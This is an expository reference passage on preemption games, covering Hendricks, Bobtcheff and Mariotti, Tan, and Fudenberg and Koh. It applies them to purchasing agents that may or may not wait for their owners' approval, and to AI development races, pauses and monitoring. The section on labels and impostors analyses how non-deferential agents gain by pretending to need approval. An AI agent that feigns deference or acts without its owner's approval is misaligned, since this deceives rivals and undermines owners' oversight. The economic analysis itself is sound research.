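In Hendricks's model, two firms consider adopting a new machine, and each is either an innovator or an imitator. An innovator may adopt at any time. An imitator lacks the staff and equipment to go first, but it can follow as well as an innovator can. Each firm knows its own type and believes its rival is an imitator with probability q. An imitator corresponds to a deferential agent whose approval comes too late for it to lead, and an innovator to a rival that does not wait for approval.

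Without this doubt, a firm adopts at T1 because its rival would otherwise adopt a moment later. The doubt makes that threat less credible. Suppose both workshops expect any agent that is free to buy the pump parts to do so on day 2. If agent A doesn't order on day 2, agent B concludes that agent A must be waiting for its owner, and it plans to buy on day 10. But if agent A is free to buy, it can then order on day 9 and gain $6,300. Agent A therefore does better by not ordering on day 2, which contradicts the workshops' expectation. Hendricks shows that the same argument rules out any plan to adopt with certainty at a later date, almost up to T2.

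In equilibrium, no firm adopts until some date τ after T1. Innovators then choose adoption dates at random between τ and T2. The longer a firm goes without adopting, the more it looks like an imitator, and by T2 every innovator has adopted. If both firms are imitators, neither ever adopts. Innovators have equal expected payoffs beforehand, but the one that adopts first ends up better off.

Hendricks took the method from a 1982 paper by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, which used doubts about an opponent to explain cooperation in a repeated game. The method also fits experiments with the centipede game, in which people seldom stop at the first move.

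### How long the quiet period lasts

Let q(t) be the probability that a rival is deferential, given that it has not moved by time t. If a non-waiting agent holds back for a short time dt, its leader payoff rises by L′(t) dt. But with probability h dt its rival moves first, and the agent gets F(t) instead of L(t). The agent is willing to choose its date at random only if the gain and the expected loss are equal, so

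h = L′(t) / [L(t) − F(t)].

Silence also changes what the agent believes. Because a deferential rival never moves first, Bayes' rule for updating probabilities implies that q(t) grows at the rate h while nobody moves:

q′(t) = q(t) · L′(t) / [L(t) − F(t)].

No non-waiting agent would hold out past T2, so q(t) must reach 1 at that date. Working backwards from T2 gives the end of the quiet period, τ:

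∫ L′(t) / [L(t) − F(t)] dt = ln(1/q), integrated from τ to T2.

Hendricks solves this for payoffs that rise in straight lines. (His T0 and T1 are the dates called T1 and T2 here.) With time and payoffs measured from T1, let L(t) = at and F(t) = bt, where a is greater than b. If T is the time from T1 to T2, the quiet period lasts

T · q^((a − b)/a).

The table shows this as a share of T, with a = 1.

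| Chance that the rival is deferential | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 5% | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 20% | 20% | 45% | 72% |

The quiet period is long when b is close to a, meaning that a follower's payoff is almost as high as a leader's. An agent then loses little by being preempted, so it keeps waiting unless its rival is very likely to move at any moment. Non-waiting agents must therefore move at a fast rate once they start. At that rate, they would all have moved before T2 if they started early, so they start late.

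The straight-line formula can greatly overstate the delay. In the cutting-machine example, with a sole owner's profit of $18,000, T1 is year 1.2 and T2 is year 9.2. If q is 5% and a and b are the average slopes between those dates, the formula gives a quiet period of 28% of T. The exact calculation gives only 5% of T, so the first purchase can come in year 1.6. L rises fastest just after T1 and flattens towards T2, so an agent that moves early gets much of the available gain.

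For the pump parts, F is zero throughout, so the equation reduces to L(τ) = q · L(T2). An agent that waits until day 10 gets the parts only if its rival is deferential, so it can expect q × $6,400, and buying at τ must be worth the same. If q is 5%, the expected value is $320 and the quiet period ends on day 2.2. Half of the agents that do not defer would plan to buy by day 2.4.

Hendricks correctly stresses that arbitrarily small doubts prevent the complete loss of rents, but small doubts may preserve very little of those rents. As q approaches zero, τ approaches T1 and the outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's.

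### Doubts about whether there is a rival

*Playing with ghosts in a Dynkin game* (De Angelis and Ekström, 2019) reaches the same result by studying players who are unsure whether they have a rival, such as a house buyer who may not know how many other offers are coming, or how quickly. In the model, the prize's value fluctuates, the loser gets nothing, and a rival may be "passive", never moving. When both players are equally unsure whether the other is passive and the prize is not yet too valuable, each can expect a lone player's payoff multiplied by the probability that the rival is passive.

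*The de Finetti problem with unknown competition* (2022) describes this as a rule of thumb for games of this kind, not yet proved in general. In *Dynkin ghost games with asymmetry and consolation*, the loser also gets a payoff. If the players are otherwise alike and waiting does not change the expected value of coming second, the less wary player can expect q times the lone player's payoff plus (1 − q) times the loser's payoff.

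De Angelis and Ekström also let the players differ in how wary they are. Suppose agent B puts the chance that agent C must wait for approval at 40%, while agent C puts the chance that agent B must wait at only 10%. Agent C is then one and a half times as likely as agent B to move at any moment before the solo optimum. Both can expect 40% of what a lone agent would get, even though waiting for the solo optimum would guarantee agent C only 10%.

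Agent B would lose nothing by announcing that it never waits for approval. Agent C would then know it had an active rival, but both would still expect 40%. Doubt about one of the two agents is enough to preserve some of the rent.

Doubt about whether a rival is deferential slows agents less if they discover the opportunity late. Suppose both workshops first hear of the pump parts on day 5, when buying already brings $3,900, and the dealer tosses a coin if two orders arrive. An agent that expects any non-deferential rival to order immediately should also order immediately, unless the chance that its rival is deferential exceeds about 44%.

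The effect is also weaker when there are many rivals, because a non-waiting agent can safely hold off until day 10 only if every rival is deferential. With n rivals, its expected gain from the pump parts is qⁿ × $6,400. If there are ten workshops and each rival has a 50% chance of being deferential, the expected gain is $12.50, and the quiet period ends about 11 minutes after the start of day 2. Even if that chance is 90%, the quiet period ends on day 3.7. A few deferential agents therefore hardly slow a large market in which the winner takes everything.

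### When approval arrives at a secret time

Imitators can never lead, but an agent that asks for approval usually gets an answer eventually. So Bobtcheff and Mariotti's model, which the previous section applied to agent A's approval, fits this case better than a model with imitators.

Suppose both agents in the market example need approval, each owner approves at a constant rate η, and neither agent can see whether the other has approval. Agents that get approval early again choose entry dates from a range, here from T1* to T2*, the date when L′(t)/L(t) has fallen to η. After T2*, the risk that a rival will get approval and enter at once outweighs the gain from waiting.

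An agent that already has approval can always wait until T2*. It then gets L(T2*) if its rival still has no approval, which has probability e^(−ηT2*). The range starts when entering for certain is worth the same:

L(T1*) = e^(−ηT2*) · L(T2*).

| Average wait for approval | Range starts (T1*) | Range ends (T2*) | Expected gain with approval before T1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Year 19.8 | Year 26.0 | 1.91 |
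| 20 years | Year 15.5 | Year 22.0 | 0.74 |
| 5 years | Year 13.9 | Year 17.5 | 0.04 |

If approvals are very rare, an agent that gets one has almost no reason to fear a rival. Both ends of the range approach T2, year 27.7, and the agent's gain approaches 2.5, as for the first firm in Reinganum's model. If approvals arrive almost immediately, each agent can be nearly sure that its rival is ready. Both ends then approach T1 and the gain approaches zero, which is Fudenberg and Tirole's result. Faster answers from owners therefore bring back the race to move first.

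In another equilibrium that Bobtcheff and Mariotti describe, each agent's entry date depends on when it got approval, not on chance. With an average wait of 20 years, an agent that has approval from the start enters in year 15.5, and one that gets it in year 10 enters in year 16.9. These dates look just as random to a rival that cannot see the approvals. In either equilibrium, the chance that both agents enter at the same instant is zero, so the model needs no special rule for ties.

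Most of the pressure comes at the start of the range. One of the agents is more likely than not to enter within a year of year 15.5, although the range lasts more than six years. The rate of first entries then falls until year 22.0 and levels off. In a market where approvals became more frequent over time, the rate would rise again. Bobtcheff and Mariotti therefore predict that patenting first slows and then speeds up.

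They compare their results with Hendricks's in terms of reputation, the probability that a silent player is unable to move. A player benefits from reputation because it encourages the rival to wait. In Hendricks's model, a firm's type never changes. Its reputation rises while it stays silent and drops to zero if it adopts, and these changes balance so that its expected future reputation always equals its current one.

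When approvals can arrive, an agent's reputation for being unable to move tends to weaken. In the market example, where the average wait is 20 years, an agent has a 46% chance of still lacking approval in year 15.5 and 33% in year 22.0. A rival that sees no entry during those years becomes more confident that the agent lacks approval, but more slowly than if approval could never come. After accounting for the chance that the agent enters and so reveals that it can move, its expected reputation falls at the rate η.

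Erosion also makes the agents stop waiting sooner. If a third of agents could never get approval and the rest were free from the start, the free agents would choose dates between years 15.8 and 27.7. When approvals arrive at random, a third of agents still lack approval in year 22.0, but those with approval no longer wait by then.

### Labels, audits and impostors

These effects depend on rivals being unable to tell which agents need approval. An agent's habits may reveal that it needs approval, for example if it always takes an hour to accept an offer. If a developer announces that all its agents ask before buying, anyone who recognizes one of them knows that it is deferential.

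Payment systems already record some of this information. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for purchases by AI agents, defines two modes. In "Human Present" mode, the user approves the final purchase. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves limits in advance and the agent completes the purchase alone. The seller and the payment provider can check whose signature authorized the order. An earlier version requires that the payment network or card issuer always be told which mode applied.

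Neither version sends the record to competing buyers. The record also comes with an order, so it cannot show whether an agent that has not yet ordered is waiting for its owner. Past orders would be only a rough guide, since the same user could choose a different mode next time.

Non-waiting agents have good reason to pretend to be deferential. When q is 5%, a non-waiting agent can expect $320 from the pump parts. If its rival believed this agent had to wait for approval, the agent could buy just before day 10 and gain almost $6,400. If agents could claim to be deferential without proof, they all would, and rivals would learn nothing from the claim.

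A record of past behavior could expose impostors, because an agent that buys early without approval shows that it does not defer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations whose agents deal with one another, recommends such records but warns that they depend on agents having persistent identities. Otherwise, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

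The framework also recommends claims that others can verify without seeing the details behind them. For example, a buyer could prove that it has enough money without revealing its account balance. An agent could similarly prove that it needs approval without revealing when it expects an answer. This would suit agent A in the market example, which gained nothing when agent B knew the exact approval date but had an expected gain of 0.49 when approval came at a random and secret time.

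Reliable labels would change the outcome for both types of agent. The table gives expected payoffs in the cutting-machine example, in thousands of dollars, when the sole owner's profit is $18,000. It assumes that a deferential agent cannot lead but can follow without delay, and that two deferential agents never buy. Without deferential agents, each workshop's expected payoff would be 78.7.

| Chance that the rival is deferential | Types hidden: non-waiting agent gets | Types hidden: deferential agent gets | Types labelled: non-waiting agent gets | Types labelled: deferential agent gets |
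|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.0 | 81.9 | 79.9 | 92.8 |
| 20% | 87.4 | 86.9 | 83.5 | 93.9 |
| 50% | 94.7 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 96.2 |

When types are hidden, deferential agents do almost as well as non-waiting agents. A non-waiting agent could imitate a deferential one until year 9.2 without lowering its expected payoff. Their payoffs would then differ only if the rival was also deferential, in which case the non-waiting agent would buy the machine and get 102.7 instead of 100.

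With labels, a non-deferential agent that meets a deferential one waits until year 9.2, which benefits both. But when two non-deferential agents meet, they know that neither has to wait, and they race as if deferential agents did not exist. When q is 5%, labels delay the purchase for years in the few cases where only one agent is deferential, but bring it forward in the many cases where neither is. The average payoff across all agents falls from 82.0 to 80.5.

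Agents' types may not stay hidden if agents can prove them. A deferential agent in this example has a strong incentive to prove that it needs approval, since its payoff rises by more than 10 when q is 5%. If all deferential agents do this, rivals will correctly assume that an agent without proof does not wait. For the pump parts, a deferential agent has no such incentive, because it gets nothing either way, and a non-waiting agent's average gain is q × $6,400 with or without labels.

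Publicity has similarly mixed effects in other preemption games. In the patent race studied by Hopenhayn and Squintani, firms that can see each other's progress file sooner. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when firms differ in how much they disclose about a risky project, rules that push all of them to disclose more can make society worse off. Rivals in that study learn about the project itself from disclosed test results, whereas they learn only how long they can safely wait from a label showing that an agent needs approval.

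## Does the danger of a wrong action make rivals hold back?

In the previous section, agents held back because they doubted that a rival could move. They might also hold back because a wrong action would do great harm. If the harm falls only on the agent that acts, it lowers L and so delays T1. But some mistakes would ruin the rival as well, and recent models of races between AI developers seem to give conflicting results about the effect of this shared danger. It does not slow the race at all in one model, but it can end the race in others.

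(The workshop examples and worked figures in this section are this reference's own calculations from the published formulas, except where the text credits them to a source.)

### How a shared loss cancels

Suppose the two workshops share a power line, and a dealer offers a single used furnace for $10,000. There is an 80% chance that the line can carry the load, in which case the furnace is worth V to the workshop that installs it. Otherwise the line burns out, the furnace is useless and each workshop loses $100,000.

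These payoffs follow Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model of two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Let I be the cost of acting, π the probability that the action is safe, D the loss to each side if it is not, and S the follower's share of the prize. Then

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

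F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because the follower suffers from the leader's mistake as much as the leader does. It therefore drops out when L = F, which leaves

V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π].

This threshold plays the same role as T1, but it is a value of the prize instead of a date. If the losing workshop gets no share of the furnace, V_P is $12,500, whether a burnt-out line would cost each workshop $100 or $1 million.

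A workshop that had no rival would buy only if L were above zero, which requires V to exceed

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π],

or $37,500 here. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Inside it, each side acts at an expected loss to keep the other from acting first. If the furnace is worth $30,000, the buyer can expect to lose $6,000, but a workshop whose rival buys can expect to lose $20,000.

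A larger loss raises V_S and leaves V_P unchanged, so the region widens. When S is zero, the region's width is (1 − π)D/π, which is $25,000 for the furnace and would be $250,000 if the loss were ten times as large. Tan's formula subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, but the conclusion is the same. A planner who counted the losses of both workshops would wait until the furnace was worth $62,500.

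Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike avoids the war, so the loss is included in L but not F. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. With the furnace's figures, the threshold would be $37,500 and would rise with D.

Danger can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose agent B believes its own installation would be safe with probability 0.8 and agent A's with probability only 0.75. Buying first then lowers the chance of a burnt-out line by five percentage points, which is worth $5,000 to agent B, so agent B's threshold falls from $12,500 to $6,250. If the loss were $200,000, agent B would buy a worthless furnace just to stop agent A from getting it. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium".

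### Where the loss does not cancel

The loss is the same whether a workshop leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two. But if neither workshop buys, the line stays intact and both get zero. At a value of $30,000, zero is better than leading or following, so a workshop that was sure its rival would never buy would not buy either.

What matters is how likely the rival is to buy. Suppose both agents must decide at the same moment, the dealer tosses a coin if both order, and q is the chance that the other agent orders. Write g for πV − I, the expected gain before counting the disaster, and x for (1 − π)D, the expected loss from it. Ordering is better than holding back if

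q > (x − g) / (x − g/2).

For the furnace, g is $14,000 and x is $20,000, so an agent should order only if it thinks its rival is more than 46% likely to order. If the loss were $1 million instead of $100,000, the threshold would be 96%. The size of the loss therefore matters a lot while each side still thinks the other may hold back.

Tan assumes that the danger of a wrong action does not make rivals hold back. Using another model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation find that both sides can hold back when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins. Once a race is under way, Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as the default.

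That default needs a reason, such as the prospect of a safer action later. Tan assumes that safety research makes deployment safer over time, according to π = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ here is the speed of learning, not a rival's rate of acting. Suppose AGI is worth 100, deploying it costs 10 and λ is 0.1 a year.

| Loss to each side | Leading pays as much as following | Leading pays more than zero | Both sides together gain |
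|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Year 1.1 | Year 8.0 | Year 12.0 |
| 1,000 | Year 1.1 | Year 25.0 | Year 31.5 |

In either row, deployment eventually becomes worth more than doing nothing. Somebody will deploy then, so each side would gain by deploying slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to year 1.1, when the chance of disaster is still 90%. Tan's conclusion holds here because both sides know that deployment will one day be worthwhile.

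Suppose that research can never raise the probability of safety above 90%. With a loss of 100, leading is still worth up to 70, and the race unravels as before. With a loss of 1,000, leading is worth −20 at best, so no later date sets off the undercutting. It is now an equilibrium for neither side ever to deploy, which it was not with the smaller loss. The race in year 1.1 is also still an equilibrium, because a side that expects its rival to deploy at any moment does better to go first.

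This also qualifies Tan's prediction that a "warning shot" (a serious but survivable AI disaster) would not slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or on sharing the prize. A disaster that raised everyone's estimate of D would leave V_P unchanged, but it could still slow the race if each side concluded that deployment would not be worthwhile for a long time, or ever, and that its rival had concluded the same.

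### When one firm's stop leads to another

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why firms that would support a joint pause find it hard to stop.

In the model introduced in the first section, each of the two firms advances its technology at the same steady speed until it stops, and it cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The disaster that both fear can strike only while at least one firm is still advancing, and the chance of it at any moment depends on how far the more advanced firm has got. Once both have stopped, each continues to earn from what it has built.

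The biggest difference between this model and Tan's is that the irreversible move here is to stop, whereas in a preemption game it is to act. A state that holds back in Tan's race could deploy a moment later, so it has done nothing that its rival can see or rely on. By contrast, a firm that stops for good permanently changes its rival's situation.

A firm with a stationary rival should continue as long as progress raises its profit at a faster proportional rate than the rate of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to set two limits on how far the race goes when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. The leading firm goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never started. It goes no further than a firm that always wrongly believes its rival has just stopped.

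The limits can be far apart, as one of their examples shows. (The choice of a year as the unit of time is this report's.) When the firms are level, further progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 80% a year, partly by enlarging the market and partly by taking customers from the rival. The disaster rate starts at 20% a year and reaches 80% after 3.5 years. The upper limit is therefore 3.5 years, and the lower limit is 1.9 years. The chance of a disaster before the race ends is 44% at the lower limit and 78% at the upper one.

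The upper limit holds because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. A firm gains most from continuing when its rival has stopped, but at the limit even that advantage is not worth the danger, so both stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument also works with more than two firms, since the last one still advancing would rather stop.

The earlier one firm stops, the longer its rival continues alone. If one firm stopped after 2 years, the other would continue until about year 2.8, because it could still take customers from the stopped firm faster than the danger grew. The race would end 8 months sooner than at the upper limit, and the chance of a disaster would fall from 78% to 64%. But the firm that stopped first would keep less than a third of the market, so it does better to continue until year 3.5 and stop together with its rival.

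A greater danger makes both limits earlier. If the disaster rate started at 40% instead of 20%, the upper limit would fall to 1.7 years. This is the opposite of Tan's result, because here the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped, because the technology already built is hazardous. Stopping then improves safety only by keeping the danger from growing, and in the example above there is no longer an upper limit. A uniformly higher level of this lasting danger prolongs the race, since firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have little left to protect.

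### When news of a stop arrives late

So far, each firm has learned immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that this news takes a random time to arrive. A firm that stops first then loses customers to its rival, which keeps advancing and may still cause the disaster.

The paper's numerical example uses constant rates. If time is measured in years, a disaster strikes after one year on average while either firm is advancing, and the discount rate is 10% a year. If both firms stop now, each firm's future profit is worth 10 times its current yearly profit. That multiple falls to 1.18 if both race forever, and to 0.74 for a firm that stops while its rival never does.

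If a rival will stop when it learns that a firm has stopped, stopping first is worthwhile as long as the news takes less than 15 years on average to arrive. A disaster would probably end the race within a year or two, but a joint stop is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance of the news arriving in time is enough. If the news takes longer than 15 years on average, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes, although they may also stop together.

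Faster news rules out endless racing, but the firms can still fight the war of attrition mentioned earlier over who stops second. Fudenberg and Koh show that this war is short when news is fast, because a firm that outlasts its rival gains only what it can earn before it learns that the rival has stopped.

### When firms do not trust each other

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and the other kind "rational". Rational firms can then stop in two ways. One firm may stop first and hope that its rival follows, or both may stop on the same date without waiting for proof.

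Faster news makes going first more attractive, because a rational rival will respond sooner, but it makes stopping together less attractive. A firm that expects its rival to stop on the agreed date can continue until it sees that the rival has stopped. If news is fast, the firm loses little by doing this and protects itself against a crazy rival. But if both firms reason this way, neither stops on the agreed date.

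The table shows how likely a firm must think it is that its rival is rational, using the same constant rates.

| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | Every equilibrium is an endless race if the chance is below | Stopping first is worthwhile if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Between the two percentages, it is an equilibrium for both firms to stop immediately and also for both to race forever. This middle range doesn't exist when news takes a year or less.

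Better monitoring can eliminate one kind of restraint before it makes another possible. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8.3%. If news about the rival takes an average of two and a half years to arrive, the firms can stop together immediately. If inspectors cut this to one year, every equilibrium is an endless race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 7 months.

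The percentages are low because disaster comes so quickly in this example that a firm has little to lose by stopping. Even in the zone of high trust, the theory only limits the probability that two rational firms race forever, and does not guarantee that they stop. To get the limit, the odds at which stopping first becomes worthwhile are divided by the actual odds that a rival is rational, and the result is squared. If the chance that a rival is rational is 8.3% and news is instant, the limit is about 30%. If the chance is 50% and news takes a year, the limit is about 1.5%.

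### Pauses that can end

Real developers can resume work after a pause. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can each choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady speed, and a disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can avoid all danger by "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

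Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the speed of a full race. Suppose also that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that the discount rate is 30% a year. If the disaster rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, the results depend on two values of that rate.

Below 5% a year, the firms cannot pace together forever, because each would gain by racing no matter what the other did. Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

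At a rate of 9%, permanent pacing is worth 4.0 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing about 3.4 times. The firms can keep each other pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops. But a firm that slows down alone may be worse off. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, where the danger grows as technology gets further ahead of safety, a leader that paces until its rival catches up and then races gets 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

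The threat works only if a firm soon finds out that its rival has sped up. AI developers use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag during which a firm's progress is hidden and earns nothing. A firm that speeds up can build a lead throughout the lag, and its rival can never catch up. The table shows how long the lag can be before pacing fails.

| Disaster rate while technology is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
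|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 7% a year | 2.0 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

With a lag, racing remains an equilibrium in every row. A greater danger makes it easier for the firms to pace without seeing each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, could shorten the lag by working inside the companies and reporting on models before release.

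### Which information helps

In that model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, but in an older one, information makes a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes teams that each choose once how much safety to give up for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI is safe.

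In one case, two teams each regard the other's success as no better than a disaster. Their capabilities range from 0 to 1.5, and full safety sets a team back by 1 on that scale. The probability of a disaster is 25% if neither team knows any team's capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and 52% if each knows both. A team takes more risks when it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close behind. With five teams and no information about capabilities, the probability is 70%.

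In the older model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. Information about who is ahead can therefore intensify the rivalry, but it cannot support a promise to hold back if the others do. The gain in Fudenberg and Koh's model comes from seeing what a rival does in time to respond. An inspector who could confirm that a developer had paused, without revealing how capable its models were, would give rivals this useful information while telling them less about who is ahead.

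*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the static model to two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and declaring a moratorium. A state that pauses develops AI more slowly and without risk, and it can still win later. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In this model, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, the catastrophe can be much worse than losing the race.

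The outcome depends on C, the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds.

| Conditions | A state pauses if its rival pauses when C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the result depends more on chance | 0.8 | 2.2 |
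| Winner gains 70% of the prize over the loser | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of trust. Below the lower threshold, both states race, and above the higher one, each pauses whatever the other does. A state that pauses lowers the risk that its own victory would bring, so the loss does not cancel as it does in Tan's model.

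When one state is well ahead, it may pause while its rival races. Suppose the leader would win with probability 88% if both made the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because the risk of a catastrophe outweighs what it would gain by racing. The rival still races because the leader's pause raises the rival's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is enough to outweigh the risk.

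Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes since 2023. This is weak evidence that any state has crossed a threshold. A poll can show that people are worried, but the threshold in the model depends on how that worry compares with the value a government places on winning.

Even a pause that both sides want may not last. Gan, whose model of a lone pause appeared earlier, also studies an agreement between the leader and the follower. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumed work would catch up with the leader. In Gan's example, the leader would have 12 months to respond at the start, but less than 6 after two years. A shorter response time requires more monitoring, which becomes too costly for the countries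 after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

### What carries over to an agent waiting for approval

These models concern firms and states whose mistakes could destroy their rivals, but a purchasing agent's mistake usually hurts its owner or people outside the market. In the furnace example, the result depends on who bears the loss. The last column covers the case where agent B knows that agent A will never buy.

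| Who loses $100,000 if the line burns out | Agent B buys from this value if it expects agent A to buy | Agent B buys from this value if agent A never will |
|---|---|---|
| Only the workshop that installs the furnace | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| Only other users of the line | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Both workshops | $12,500 | $37,500 |

Each agent is cautious whatever the other does if the buyer alone bears the loss from a wrong action, but the danger restrains neither agent if outsiders bear the loss. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the latter case to become common, because companies gain from using agents whose work nobody has checked while much of the risk falls on others.

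Agent A's restraint changes agent B's threshold only in the last row. At a value of $30,000, agent B's only reason to buy is the fear that agent A will. If agent A cannot buy without approval and its owner will refuse, agent B does better to leave the furnace alone. Agent A's deference then prevents its rival's purchase, whereas with the pump parts it only delayed it. At $50,000, agent B would buy anyway.

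The owner's refusal matters more than the fact that agent A asks. If the chance that she approves before agent B acts is a, agent B's expected loss is a × $20,000 if it holds back and $6,000 if it buys. It therefore holds back only if a is below 30%. If a burnt-out line would cost each workshop $1 million, agent B would hold back as long as a was below 93%.

However, she will approve the purchase if she expects agent B to buy, because she then faces the same choice between losing $6,000 and losing $20,000. Requiring human approval does not remove the fear that drives the race, because the human can share it. A rule that forbids the purchase until an electrician has tested the line would reassure agent B more than a requirement to ask her.

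When entering the market was safe, agent A gained if agent B could not see whether approval had come. When the danger is shared, that secrecy may lead agent B to buy because it suspects that agent A already has approval. The threat to race later supports pacing between AI developers, but it does not work for a single furnace because agent A can no longer respond by racing once agent B has installed it. The threat could work if the two workshops expected to compete over many such purchases.

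## Do people and AI agents behave as the theory predicts?

In experiments, people act sooner when they have rivals, roughly as the theory predicts. But in some games, few people act so early that there is nothing left to gain. Language models differ sharply in similar games, and adding one fact to a prompt can make a model act early instead of waiting. In everyday use, many people have stopped checking their agents' actions one by one, though the best figures on this come from programming, where people seldom compete with rivals to act first.

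(The calculations that apply these results to the workshops and their agents are this reference's own.)

### People competing for one prize

Anderson and colleagues tested their model of investors with hidden costs on 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student watched the value of an investment on a screen. The value started at 50 and moved up or down by 3% five times a second, with a slight upward drift. The opportunity vanished at a random moment, after about half a minute on average in one setting and a little over a minute in the other. A student who pressed the space bar before then earned the current value minus a private cost between 50 and 80.

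The students played ten rounds alone, then 25 rounds in randomly formed groups of three, and then ten more rounds alone. In each of the 600 group contests, only the first student to press earned anything. Nobody learned what the others had done until the round was over.

| Situation | Predicted threshold for the middle cost, 65 | Median value at which students invested |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, opportunity vanishes sooner | 97.5 | About 80 |
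| Alone, opportunity lasts longer | 117 | About 87 |
| Two rivals, either setting | Just under 70 | 66 to 67 |

The students invested close to the predicted values when they had rivals but much too early when they were alone, so rivals lowered the median by only about half as much as the theory predicts. Inexperience does not seem to explain this, because the solo rounds at the end gave similar, though noisier, results.

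When only one agent waits for approval, its rival faces no risk of being preempted. If people run the rival or set its price targets, however, it may still act well before the time that would be best if it had no competitor.

Two more predictions held. How long the opportunity lasted clearly affected students playing alone but had no detectable effect on students with rivals. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the contests, and the one with the highest cost won fewer than 5%. When the student with the second-lowest cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs were usually close, with a median gap of 2.5 points.

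The students did not follow the equilibrium strategy in detail. In theory, an investor's markup over cost should shrink by about one point for every three points that cost rises. Most students seem to have added about five points whatever their cost was. Anderson and colleagues calculate that the best fixed markup is nearly as good as the equilibrium strategy, earning within one cent a round of it. When they gave more weight to the rounds in which a student had more to gain, the results moved closer to the theory.

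Markups also fell with experience, which the theory does not predict. The fitted trends start at 7.1 and 7.8 points in the two settings, almost exactly the best fixed markups if everyone uses a fixed markup, and fall to about 4.4 and 2.7 by the 25th round. The best fixed markup against the other students' actual choices was 7.5, so practice led the students to act too early for their own good. This is possibly because the screen showed them after each round who had beaten them and at what value, which may have made lost prizes more vivid than small profits.

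### Games that people allow to continue

The results are very different for the centipede game, which in theory ends at the first move. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), pairs of people played a version in which the pot doubled each time a player passed instead of taking the larger share. Only 37 of 662 games, or 6%, ended at the first move.

One explanation, from Hendricks's model, is that even a small doubt about the opponent can make waiting worthwhile. Another is generosity. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses as its benchmark an experiment in which 326 people played one of two centipede games. If nobody stopped, both players got nothing in one game and equal shares in the other. In theory the ending makes no difference, but the prospect of an equal split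 encouraged people to keep passing. People who cared more about others' earnings, as measured by a separate task, also cooperated more.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hidden costs leave the winner of the investment game with a profit, so students only had to give up some of their markup to play it well. In the centipede game, people have to give up nearly all of a growing pot because of a long chain of reasoning about what the other player will do. The evidence that rivalry makes people act earlier is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it uses up the whole rent, at least among people with little practice. If the workshops' owners did their own buying, they might well buy the pump parts between day 2 and day 10.

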